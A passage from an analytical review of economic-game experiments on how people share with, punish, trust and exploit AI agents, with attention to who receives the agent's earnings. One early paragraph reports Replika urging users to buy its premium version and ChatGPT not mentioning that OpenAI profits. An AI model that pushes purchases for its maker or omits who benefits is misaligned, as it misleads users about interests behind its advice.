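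A rough calculation suggests that these beliefs do not explain everything. If the 41.9% had chosen like people told that nobody gets the money (9.4% non-selfish choices), and the rest like people told that a person does (about 24%), the overall rate would have been about 18%. It was 14.5%. Some of the rest thought that the machine kept the money, which would lower the rate. Others may have suspected that a person was involved but felt free to ignore the suspicion.

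Outside the laboratory, people often don't know who profits either. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, which its maker sells as a companion, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided making a recommendation and said it did not personally benefit, but didn't mention that OpenAI would. If the experiment is a guide, users who have to guess who profits will often choose the answer that costs them least.

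### When keeping the money is also efficient

If nobody receives the machine's money, a participant who keeps money from the machine is also making the efficient choice, meaning the one that leaves people with the most in total. Suppose a participant can give up £1 so that the machine's account shows £3 more. If nobody can ever spend the £3, the participant is £1 poorer and nobody else is richer. Even someone who cared about other people exactly as much as about themselves would keep the pound, so a β near zero need not mean that participants think people owe machines nothing.

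The model can't separate these explanations. Let m be what £1 in the partner's account is worth to somebody, compared with £1 paid to a human. It is 1 if a person gets the money and 0 if the participant thinks that no one gains anything. The most a player would then pay to add £1 to the partner's account is

c = m × β / (1 − β)

Two participants who pay nothing in all 30 rounds may have different reasons. One keeps the usual human weight (β = 0.35) but thinks the machine gains nothing from the money (m = 0). This participant has the same standard of fairness as before but sees no one to apply it to. The other thinks the machine does gain from the money (m = 1) but that its gains don't matter (β = 0), which is a different standard for machines.

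The distinction matters to anyone who wants to build people's values into an allocator. Suppose participants learned that the database agent from the university example finds papers that dozens of students will need next week. A participant who had set m at 0 should then change their mind, without giving up any principle. A designer who had recorded the original answer as "AI agents count for nothing" would have mistaken a factual assumption for a value.

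Some participants seem to have given the machine's earnings a little weight. They made slightly more non-selfish choices when the machine kept its earnings (13.4%) than when nobody received them (9.4%). Even when no human received the machine's earnings, participants also seemed to care whether a choice increased the two players' combined payoff, which makes sense only if they gave the machine's payoff some value. Only 3% to 5% made the non-selfish choice when it gave the machine more without increasing the combined payoff. Some may have thought the machine could use the money, while others may simply have added up the numbers on the screen.

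The treatments with a human beneficiary are easier to interpret because £1 in the machine's account is £1 for a person, so m should be 1 for anyone who believed the instructions. The fall from 54p to about 32p is therefore the experiment's best estimate of a machine penalty that doesn't depend on the money going to waste. It still doesn't measure what people think they owe a machine, because a person bears the loss. No treatment involved an AI agent that participants believed could itself be better or worse off.

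### When giving may pay

Who receives an AI agent's earnings does not always affect how people treat it. In *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), 229 people, mostly students, decided how much of $10 to send to a partner in a trust game. The partner was a human, a robot, or a robot whose earnings went to a passive participant. Participants knew that the robots returned an amount drawn at random from what real people had returned after the same investment.

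Investors sent an average of $6.01 to the human, $6.11 to the robot alone and $6.18 to the robot that earned money for someone. There is no sign of a difference, though with samples this small the study could have missed one of up to about a dollar. Sending money in this game can be a good bet, and the bet was the same in all three versions, so an investor who cared only about their own earnings had no reason to consider who received the rest.

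Guilt did depend on the beneficiary, as investors who gave less felt guiltier if a person lost out, even when they dealt with that person through a robot. An investment one standard deviation larger went with 0.54 standard deviations less guilt when the partner was human, 0.32 less when the partner was a robot earning money for a person, and no less when it was a robot alone. Investors felt little guilt overall, averaging around 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the pattern matches what von Schenk and colleagues found with money.

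### Which earlier findings this puts in doubt

Some economists have used machine players to remove fairness concerns from their experiments. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 studies with computer players. Seven of them used a public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits the whole group. When computers replaced the other players, people contributed about half as much. Because a computer gains nothing from a contribution, researchers usually attributed the lost half to concern for others and the remaining half to confusion about the rules.

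For that purpose, the results from von Schenk and colleagues are fairly reassuring, because most concern for the partner disappeared when no human benefited. More of it remained when participants were told nothing about who received the money (14.5% of choices were non-selfish) than when they were told that nobody did (9.4%). A researcher who says nothing may therefore mistake some generosity for confusion. March also notes that the experimenter keeps what the computer earns, so participants could be generous toward the experimenter, a possibility most researchers have ignored. In an experiment by Yamakawa and Okano that he cites, contributions rose when people received a computer's earnings.

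The same experiments are poor evidence of how people would treat an AI agent whose gains matter to someone. March's finding that people act more selfishly toward computers comes partly from studies designed to remove concern for others. Von Schenk and colleagues raise the same issue about research showing that people cooperate less when they learn that their partner is a machine. Participants in that research knew nothing about the machine's earnings, and they might have cooperated more if they had been told that a person would benefit.

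The same doubt applies to the average difference in sharing that Zhou and colleagues calculated (g = −0.65). If most of the nine studies they combined did not say who would receive the machine's share, the figure reflects both lower concern for machines and participants' guess that the money would help nobody. The thesis that found people no more generous to robots than to rocks has the same problem, since neither can spend money. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by warning some participants that the robot's owners would scrap it if there was no money for maintenance.

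The same doubt applies to findings on exploitation. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people take advantage of a cooperative AI agent more readily than of a cooperative human. In most of the experiments, people with an AI partner read only that their own points would be converted to money. People with a human partner read the same sentence, but they knew that their partner was reading the same instructions, so they could infer that the partner would also be paid.

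Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this by telling additional participants that the AI agent's earnings would go to the institution it represented. These participants still exploited the AI agent in the trust game, so not being told who receives the money can't be the whole explanation. But an institution is a vague beneficiary, and Karpus and colleagues accept that paying one differs from paying a particular person.

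## Do people reject unfair offers from AI agents as they do from people?

People who give little to an AI agent may simply want to keep the money, but responders who reject an offer in the ultimatum game lose money by doing so. Rejection makes sense as punishment if the responder can blame the proposer for the offer and if someone is worse off because of the proposer's loss. Both conditions are in doubt when the proposer is an AI agent.

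In the model of weighted payoffs, a responder rejects an unfair offer only if they put enough negative weight on the proposer's payoff. If that weight is w, accepting $2 out of $10 is worth (1 − w) × 2 + w × 8, or 2 + 6w, and rejecting is worth nothing, so the responder rejects only if w is below −1/3. For an offer of $1, the threshold is −1/8. Von Schenk and colleagues found an average weight of −0.07 for people behind a human partner, which is not negative enough for either rejection. People who reject must therefore dislike being behind much more than average, or be angry about what the proposer did. If the responder knows that nobody gets the machine's money, the w × 8 term disappears, and no amount of ill will makes rejecting worthwhile. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what influences these decisions, lists the lack of an opportunity to punish among the reasons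 people accept unfair offers.

In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does. Yamagishi and colleagues found that about 40% of participants still rejected unfair offers. People evidently can reject an offer for reasons other than wanting to make the proposer poorer, so someone who rejects a machine's offer need not believe that the machine has anything to lose.

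### Unequal outcomes or unkind intentions

There are two main theories of why people reject low offers. On the outcome-based theory, they dislike having less than someone else, so $2 out of $10 should bother them whoever or whatever made the offer. On the intention-based theory, they are angry that someone chose to treat them badly, and they would accept the same $2 if nobody had chosen it.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, separated the effects of intentions and outcomes by varying who or what chose the division. Some offers came from another person who would keep the rest, while a computer picked others at random. People accepted unequal offers more often when the computer had picked them, even though another participant still stood to get the larger share. Dislike of inequality alone can't explain this difference, so intentions matter, although outcomes may matter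 too.

Replacing the proposer with an AI agent can change both who chose the offer and who profits from it. The theories make different predictions depending on where the money goes.

| Who chooses the offer | Who gets the rest | If people dislike unequal outcomes | If people resent unkind intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The same person | Rejections | Rejections |
| A random device | Another person | As many rejections | Fewer |
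| An AI agent | Another person | As many rejections | Fewer, unless people blame the agent |
| An AI agent | Nobody | Fewer, unless people mind being behind a machine | Fewer, unless people blame the agent |

### The brain-scanning experiment of 2003

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known comparison of human and computer proposers. Nineteen participants each met ten people they thought would be their partners, then responded to offers while lying in a brain scanner. Ten offers supposedly came from those people and ten from a computer. The researchers had set all the offers in advance and made the two sets identical: five even splits of $10, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

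Participants rejected about 47% of $2 offers and 61% of $1 offers from people. The reported test statistics imply that they rejected about 16% and 34% of the same offers from the computer. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests seem to treat the 38 answers to each kind of offer as independent, although 19 people gave two each, so the tests probably overstate the certainty.

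The anterior insula, a brain region associated with pain, disgust and anger, was also more active when unfair offers came from people than when they came from the computer. Participants whose insula responded more strongly rejected more of the low offers (a correlation of 0.45 in the right insula). Unfair offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, but activity there did not predict rejection by itself. Sanfey and colleagues proposed that the two regions compete, with the insula representing anger at the offer and the prefrontal cortex representing the aim of earning money.

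This account is plausible, but the insula also responds to hunger and thirst, so its activity doesn't establish that participants were angry. *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-scanning study of 63 responders, further complicates the account. It attributes an active role in accepting unfair offers to the dorsal anterior cingulate, whose activity Sanfey and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of conflict between the two motives.

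The larger problem is that the computer had no intentions for participants to resent and no use for the money, so both theories can explain why people rejected fewer of its offers. Blount's experiment is better evidence that intentions matter, because a person profited regardless of who or what chose the division.

### Ultimatum offers from newer AI agents

People may see intentions in a language model that they would not have seen in the computer of 2003. If so, they would probably reject its low offers more often than they rejected the computer's, and the gap in rejection rates between human and machine proposers would shrink.

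In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 people online were told that another person or "a recently developed AI" had offered them $0.10 out of $1, and that each player would earn their share if they accepted. They rejected the offer 62.5% of the time when it came from a person and 50.8% when it came from the AI. In the 2003 experiment, the rejection rates for the same proportion of the money were 61% and about 34%, respectively. The rate for human proposers is almost the same in both studies, but the gap has fallen from about 26 percentage points to 12. We would expect this if people now hold machines more responsible. But the sums and settings were very different, and with only 19 people in the older experiment, the narrowing could easily be chance.

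The paper explains the remaining gap differently. Participants thought the AI relied more on reason than on feeling, and the paper argues that this led them to reason about the money too. However, participants answered the questions about the proposer only after accepting or rejecting the offer, so some may have fitted their answers to their choice. The paper also acknowledges that people may expect less moral behaviour from an AI.

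*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (2025) found the opposite result in a 21-round game. When an offer gave participants less than the other player, they rejected it more often and felt worse about it if it came from an AI rather than a person. When an offer gave them more, they rejected it less often if it came from an AI. Being ahead of a machine seems to trouble people less, which fits the evidence from von Schenk and colleagues.

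The number of rounds may explain part of the conflict. A rejection in a single-round game can only punish, but over many rounds it may also teach the partner to make better offers. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* notes that participants in other repeated games have tried to train an AI in this way. Someone who rejects for this reason need not be angry or blame the AI.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, varied both the kind of algorithm and who profited from it. One algorithm imitated human behaviour, another maximised its gains, and a third came without an explanation. Participants generally treated all of them like human opponents, when making offers and when responding. This fits poorly with the intention-based theory, which predicts more rejections for the algorithm that maximised its gains because it is the closest of the three to a selfish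 proposer.

Participants were more willing to give up money when a person received the algorithm's earnings. Proposers give up money by offering more and responders by rejecting offers, so we have to look at the two roles separately before calling this generosity.

### Bargaining over several stages with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides that breakdown for a longer negotiation. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants, mostly students, each played ten rounds against either another participant or GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. In each round, an opener proposed how to divide 100 points, each worth 40 yen. A responder who refused made a counteroffer, and an opener who refused that made a final offer. If the responder refused the final offer, both got nothing.

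Points lost value when agreement was delayed. The opener's points kept 60% of their value in the second stage and 36% in the third, while the responder's kept 40% and then 16%. If both players cared only about money, the opener could keep almost everything in the third stage, worth 36 points. In the second stage, the responder would then have to offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keep 40, which would be worth 16. An opening offer of 16 should therefore be enough, but almost nobody offered so little.

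Each of the three treatments had 26 participants. In the first, they bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. In the third, they bargained with an AI agent, and each participant's pay was equally likely to depend on their own points or on the points an AI agent had earned against someone else. The instructions did not say explicitly that a participant's own AI opponent might be earning money for another person, but 24 of the 26 said afterwards that they had known.

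| Opponent | Who could get its points | Average opening offer by people | Even splits, out of 130 | Offers below 50 that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The opponent | 41.7 | 27 | 15 of 102 (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Nobody | 38.2 | 9 | 18 of 129 (14.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Another participant | 38.3 | 11 | 3 of 126 (2.4%) |

People offered GPT-5.4 slightly less than they offered each other, but they may have been trying to earn more points. Fu and colleagues separately recorded 100 of the model's responses to each possible offer. It accepted 30 points 62% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed that the person who made the first offer get 60 points, which the delay reduced to 36. That person could expect about 57 points from offering 30, 61.5 from offering 38, and 50 from an even split. Participants offered close to the most profitable amount,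 so they may have learned what the model would accept without considering what it deserved.

These offers were not detectably higher when the beneficiary was human. The estimated increase was 0.3 points with a standard error of 1.65, so a real increase of up to about 3.5 points is possible, which is as large as the gap between human and AI opponents. Fu and colleagues suggest that openers' position was so strong that a mild concern for the beneficiary could not outweigh it.

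Responders reacted much more. They rejected unfair offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as unfair offers from people when nobody received its points, but almost never when another participant might receive them. This was even though rejecting now cost them less, because their own points had only half the chance of determining their pay. The simplest explanation is that they did not want to take money from a participant who had done nothing wrong.

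This is evidence that people don't reject offers in this game mainly because they dislike unequal outcomes. When GPT-5.4 offered 40 points and kept 60, accepting could leave another person better off than the responder only if GPT-5.4's points could go to someone. If responders mainly minded being behind other people, they should have rejected more often when there was a beneficiary, but they rejected far less often.

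The result depends on few people, though. In Fu and colleagues' simplest test, the probability of such a large fall by chance is below 0.1%, but the test treats each participant's repeated answers as independent. In their regression, which allows for the repetition, the probability is below 5%. The 18 rejections in the treatment without a beneficiary could have come from a few participants who each rejected repeatedly.

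Rejection rates for people and GPT-5.4 were similar overall, but they diverged over time. In the first five rounds, they did not differ significantly. In the last five, participants accepted nearly every offer from the model but still rejected some unfair offers from people, a significant difference even after controlling for the size of the offer. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants learned from experience to see unfairness by people as deliberate. But GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds and almost always opened with 40 points, so participants may instead have learned that rejecting its offers achieved nothing.

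That fixed opening also limits the comparison with Sanfey's 2003 study. People typically offer one another about 40%, and Sanfey's participants accepted the vast majority of even 30% offers. Their responses to human and computer proposers differed clearly at 10% and 20%, which GPT-5.4 hardly ever offered. Equal treatment at 40% therefore doesn't rule out a large gap at those lower offers.

The older finding seems to hold, in a weaker form, for a single very low offer. But the gap is absent or reversed in some of the newer experiments, so the finding doesn't apply to AI agents in general. None of the newer experiments varied only how deliberate the AI agent's offer appeared, so we can't tell from them whether apparent intentions are the reason for the gap.

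### Tolerance or lower expectations

People may accept an offer even if they consider it unfair. After the 2003 experiment, 58% of participants said that any offer below $5 was unfair, and the other 42% said the same of any offer below $3. So all of them considered $2 unfair, yet they accepted about five in six of the computer's $2 offers. The lower rejection rate for the computer's offers reflects less willingness to give up money in protest, not a looser standard of fairness.

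The Osaka participants' feelings also suggest that they did not find GPT-5.4's offers more acceptable than people's. Those who had bargained with the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who had bargained with people, but they felt less respected. When the model's points were linked to another participant's pay, they seemed to feel somewhat more respected, although the evidence for this is weak.

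People may accept more unfair offers from an AI agent because they don't hold it responsible for how it treats them. In four experiments with 2,425 participants, *AI-induced indifference* found that people blamed an AI less than a human for unfair behaviour. After an AI treated them unfairly, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision. The AI's unfairness seems to have made fairness feel less worth defending, since patience with a machine would not explain leniency toward a person.

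People rate rejecting a machine's offer as more appropriate than rejecting a person's, according to Niszczota and Antoniou, so courtesy toward the machine doesn't explain this leniency. *For What It's Worth* (2022) let responders choose their opponent in an ultimatum experiment with 480 participants, and many preferred a human to an autonomous AI system even when this cost them money. Experiments that assign opponents can't detect this preference, so someone who accepts $2 from an AI agent might still have paid to avoid bargaining with it.

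## Do people exploit AI agents that cooperate?

The prisoner's dilemma shows how people respond to good treatment, rather than to bad treatment such as a low offer. A player whose partner cooperates can earn more by defecting, and people in the United States do this more often when the partner is an AI agent than when it is a human. The gap is much smaller in Japan, and it has disappeared in some experiments where the AI agent behaved fairly or belonged to a mostly human group.

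### Exploitation and distrust

Karpus and colleagues used these payoffs, in points worth two cents each:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Player 70, partner 70 | Player 0, partner 100 |
| **Player defects** | Player 100, partner 0 | Player 30, partner 30 |

Defecting earns the player 30 points more whatever the partner does, but people can do so for different reasons. Some defect out of distrust, because they expect the partner to defect and don't want to end up with nothing. Others exploit the partner: they expect the partner to cooperate and want 100 points instead of 70, even though the partner loses 70 as a result. The choice looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask players what they expect, or tell them what the partner has already done.

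The weights that von Schenk and colleagues estimated can be used to separate two motives for defecting, distrust and exploitation. Players' average weight on a human partner's payoff was 0.35 when they were ahead and −0.07 when they were behind. If a player with these weights is sure that the partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 70 and defecting is worth 0.65 × 100 = 65, so the player cooperates. If the player is sure that the partner will defect, cooperating is worth −7 and defecting is worth 30. The player therefore cooperates only if at least 88% confident that the partner will too. When the partner was a machine whose earnings go to a person, the weight when ahead was about 0.24. Defecting on a cooperative machine is then worth 76, so the player defects however much they trust it. Proof that an AI agent is reliable would therefore reduce distrust but also make it safer to exploit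 the agent.

### Expectations and choices in four games

Karpus and colleagues had about 1,000 people in the United States play a single round of one of four games with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as human players had. Participants read that developers were building the AI to reason much as humans do. They also predicted what their partner would choose.

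In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. Chicken resembled the prisoner's dilemma, except that two defectors got nothing and a lone cooperator got 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators got 100 each, a defector got 50 whatever the other player did, and a lone cooperator got nothing.

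| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, although they expected about as much cooperation from both, so distrust does not explain the difference. The trust game gives the clearest evidence, because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated. Among second players, 75% (55 of 73) chose the equal split with a human partner, compared with 34% (26 of 77) with an AI agent. First players, who had no opportunity to exploit anyone, cooperated with AI agents (78%) about as often as with humans (74%).

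The Stag Hunt tests whether people want to beat machines. A player who defects on a cooperative partner finishes 50 points ahead of that partner but earns 50 points less than they would have by cooperating. Few people gave up points to outdo an AI agent, which suggests that people exploited AI agents in the other games mainly for the money.

The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Among people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI agent, as we would expect if people exploit cooperative AI agents. But the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the overall gaps in both games would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

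### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games.

| Cooperated with | Human, US | AI, US | Human, Japan | AI, Japan |
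|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Many Japanese participants gave up money to return the AI agent's trust, even though nobody received the agent's points in either country. The gap between human and AI partners in the trust game was 41 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Japan. This difference between the countries is statistically significant. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

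The paper's abstract describes exploitation of AI agents as absent in Japan, but the data support only the claim that there is less of it than in the United States. The researchers calculated that their study had a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one they observed in Japan, so people there may also have a modest tendency to exploit AI agents. But a gap as large as the American one is clearly not a universal human response to machines, and a designer who measured fairness toward AI agents only in the United States would get a misleading picture.

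Participants also rated how guilty they felt, from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, and those who had exploited an AI agent averaged 0.7. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Only a quarter of Americans exploited a human in the trust game, but two-thirds exploited an AI agent, so the Americans who exploited an AI agent must include many who would have treated a human fairly. These people are presumably more prone to guilt than those who would exploit a human, yet the group's average was lower.

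Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the study can't establish this because participants reported their feelings only after the game, and those who felt guilty had exploited the agent anyway. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may more readily imagine a person who benefits from the machine's success. If so, the two countries may differ more in whether people see a person behind the machine than in what they think they owe the machine itself.

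### Agents that sometimes break their word

An AI agent's behaviour also affects how people treat it. For *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants had a new anonymous partner in every round, and each player sent two messages before choosing. The partners were either other students or agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with one of three personas. Cooperative agents sought the best joint outcome, selfish agents sought the most for themselves, and fair agents balanced the two while slightly favouring themselves. For each of the four kinds of partner, 144 participants were told whether their partners were human and 144 were not.

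Participants cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans, by 0.52 standard deviations. If cooperation rates follow a bell curve, about 70% of people with human partners cooperated more often than the average person with cooperative agents. Cooperation was 0.97 standard deviations lower with selfish agents than with humans. Participants who knew they were playing with fair agents cooperated about as often as those playing with humans (a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, not statistically significant).

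Participants cooperated about as often with fair agents as with humans overall, but they agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often and also broke those agreements more often. The published effect size implies that the gap in promise-breaking was at most about 11 percentage points.

Cooperative agents always kept their promises, while fair agents occasionally broke theirs. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke a few promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents resemble people who cooperate willingly but stop when others take advantage of them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from the personas, which also affected the agents' messages.

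The experiment's main results were the same when participants did not know whether their partners were human, so the machine label can't be the main reason cooperative agents did badly. People may exploit anyone who cooperates every time, but the experiment did not compare the agents with humans who did so. People also don't always exploit reliable partners. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that repeatedly proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether it was a human or an AI.

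### Groups, rewards and punishments

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each round, the researchers multiplied the shared fund by 1.6 and split it equally. Every player was human, but in some groups the researchers told each participant that the other three were machines, so that real differences in how humans and machines play could not affect the results.

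The experiment had five versions. In the simplest, participants saw only the group's total contribution. In the other four, they saw what each player had contributed, and in three of these they could also pay to reward other players, punish them, or do either. The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

| What participants could see or do | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
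|---|---|
| See the group total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each raised contributions, but people still contributed less to supposed machines than to humans. With both available, the researchers found no credible evidence of this gap. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. This stopped when punishment was also possible, even though people punished only 2% to 4% of the time. The threat of punishment seems to have mattered more than its use, although the researchers did not predict this pattern and call their explanation exploratory. The gap may also have narrowed partly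 because people contributed less to humans. Compared with having only one of the tools, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to humans by 1.0, though the drop could be due to chance.

Part of the penalty may also come from participants reacting to each other. Everyone in a "machine" group had been told the same thing, so if each person gave slightly less at first, the others saw a less generous group and had a reason to give less too.

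Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found no such penalty when only one group member was presented as an AI. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three humans and a bot, which the researchers labelled either a human or an AI. Each player received 100 tokens per round and saw only the group's total contribution. Average contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to 2.95. That interval may be too narrow because the analysis did not account for people in the same group influencing each other, but a large effect is unlikely.

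Mutzner and colleagues conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour and not to the fourth player's label. Participants did contribute more after others had contributed more, but it made no significant difference whether the fourth player, a bot, contributed all 100 tokens, nothing or the group's previous average. If people did not react to how much the bot contributed, it is unsurprising that they did not react to its label either.

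The researchers suggest that the human majority protected the AI agent from worse treatment. A simpler explanation is that an AI agent in a mixed group may get fair treatment because people can't shortchange it without also shortchanging one another. Each contributed token became 1.5 tokens, split equally among the four players, so someone who kept a token deprived each of two other people of 0.375 tokens, whatever the fourth player was. Participants who thought all their partners were machines had no reason to think that any person would lose. Makovi and colleagues also ran groups with only one or two supposed machines, and contributions there were no different from those in all-human groups.

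Group membership may not be the only thing that removes the penalty. Mutzner and colleagues note that *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) found no significant difference between cooperation with human partners and with AI partners in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 participants.

### What it costs to be mean to a bot

People may also exploit AI agents because other people don't object. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, tested this in a chain of games as part of five studies with 7,917 participants. A helper either shared money equally with a beneficiary or kept it all. A punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of a selfish helper's money. An investor who had seen what the helper did then decided how much money to entrust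 to the helper. About 300 people made decisions in each role in each version of the games.

Helpers shared with a human 86% of the time and with a bot 59% of the time. Punishers penalized 48% of helpers who had refused a human, but only 27% of those who had refused a bot. Investors sent 14% of their money to helpers who had refused a human and 27% to those who had refused a bot. Among helpers paired with humans, 47% mentioned principles such as morality when asked for their reasons, compared with 21% of those paired with bots. Some helpers may therefore have shared with bots to impress the people watching.

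The researchers then told investors that most people thought helpers should share, to test whether this would strengthen their preference for helpers who shared. The results were mixed. In one study, the extra money bots earned by sharing rose from 44% to 55% of the investor's funds, but the extra money for people who shared with bots did not clearly rise. In another, it rose for people who shared with bots (from 37% to 46%) but not for bots. Both analyses left out participants who did not believe the message, who may be less trusting in general. Publicising a norm may help, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people treat refusing to share with a bot as a lesser offence.

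### Do people carry the habit over to humans?

Exploiting a machine that gains nothing from money might be harmless in itself but make people less cooperative with one another. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 adults in the United States. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a person or a bot, then ten with a real person. The first partner was always a program that either cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

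In this design, the same program appeared under both labels, a comparison that the experiment with GPT-4 lacked. People cooperated less with partners described as bots, and the gap was especially clear for programs that always cooperated. So people exploit an unconditional cooperator more when they think it is a machine. But they were more forgiving of a bot that always defected. As the rounds went on, they cooperated with it more than with a supposed human who did the same.

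Those who had started with a bot then cooperated less with the real person. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of people who had started with a supposed human, and in the second they were 0.74 times. If 60% would otherwise have cooperated, the second figure means that roughly 53% would. That figure is more reliable because the second experiment avoided two problems with the first. In the first, people who had played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real, and the researchers paired them with someone who had just had the same experience.

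In the second experiment, people whose first partner had played tit-for-tat had 1.9 times the odds of cooperating with the next person as those whose first partner had chosen at random. The effect was about as large when the first partner was a bot, though it faded by the fifth round. Bots that play tit-for-tat could therefore offset some of the harm. Harrell and Traeger found that lower empathy toward bots explained part of the drop in cooperation. They followed people for only ten rounds, so it is unknown whether the drop lasts for days or grows over months of using AI agents.

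### Drivers and autonomous vehicles

Driving is a test closer to daily life. When two cars approach a narrow stretch of road, both can slow down, or one can push through and rely on the other to brake. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026), a meta-analysis of 24 articles with 5,778 participants, found that people drive less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around human-driven cars. The difference was small (g = −0.19, interval −0.31 to −0.07) and well short of the −0.65 that Zhou and colleagues found for sharing and similar behaviour. A difference of this size means that about 58% of drivers facing a human-driven car were more cooperative than the average driver facing an autonomous one.

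The penalty may be smaller on the road because pushing in front of an autonomous car often delays a passenger. A driver who refuses to let an autonomous car merge may be exploiting it by counting on it to brake, or may not trust it to merge safely. More recent studies found more cooperation, perhaps because drivers are getting used to these vehicles, but the vehicles and the research methods have also changed.

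### Respect or good strategy

Someone who cooperates with an AI agent may think the agent deserves fair treatment, or may only expect to benefit. When people play repeatedly with the same partner, even a selfish player has reason to cooperate, because the partner can retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high cooperation with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 in games with no fixed last round. Since self-interest could explain this cooperation, it is weak evidence of what people think they owe the agent.

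Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by changing partners every round. They think people cooperate with fair agents because they are willing to cooperate even when they gain nothing by it, but accept that their design does not settle the question. Changing partners may also work less well with machines, because a participant who meets ten "intelligent machines" may think of them as a single system and cooperate early in the hope that it will learn to cooperate back.

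The results for cooperative agents also cast doubt on whether participants were respecting the agents' claims. Participants rated these agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than humans, but cooperated with them less. If treating people well gave a machine a claim to be treated well in return, these agents should have done at least as well as the fair ones. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a compromise between its own interests and other people's. If so, they may think an agent that always cooperates gives nothing up and is owed nothing in return.

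The most useful evidence comes from choices that can't affect what the partner does next. In a repeated game, the last round offers such a choice if players know it is the last. If people cooperate with a fair agent only to keep it cooperative, their cooperation should fall further in that round than it does with a human. One-shot games have no later rounds to influence, but players must know whether their partner is an AI. Mutzner and colleagues ended their experiment with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and found no difference between the human and AI labels. However, they described the partner only as another member of the group, and two of the three other members were human, so participants couldn't tell whether they were playing with the AI.

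The second player's choice in the trust game is the best existing measure of whether people exploit cooperative AI agents, because the agent has already cooperated and the game ends after that choice. The 34% of Americans and 56% of Japanese who returned an AI agent's trust gave up 30 points and got nothing in return. Some may have thought the agent had earned a share, while others may have split the points equally out of habit, as some people do when the other player is a rock.

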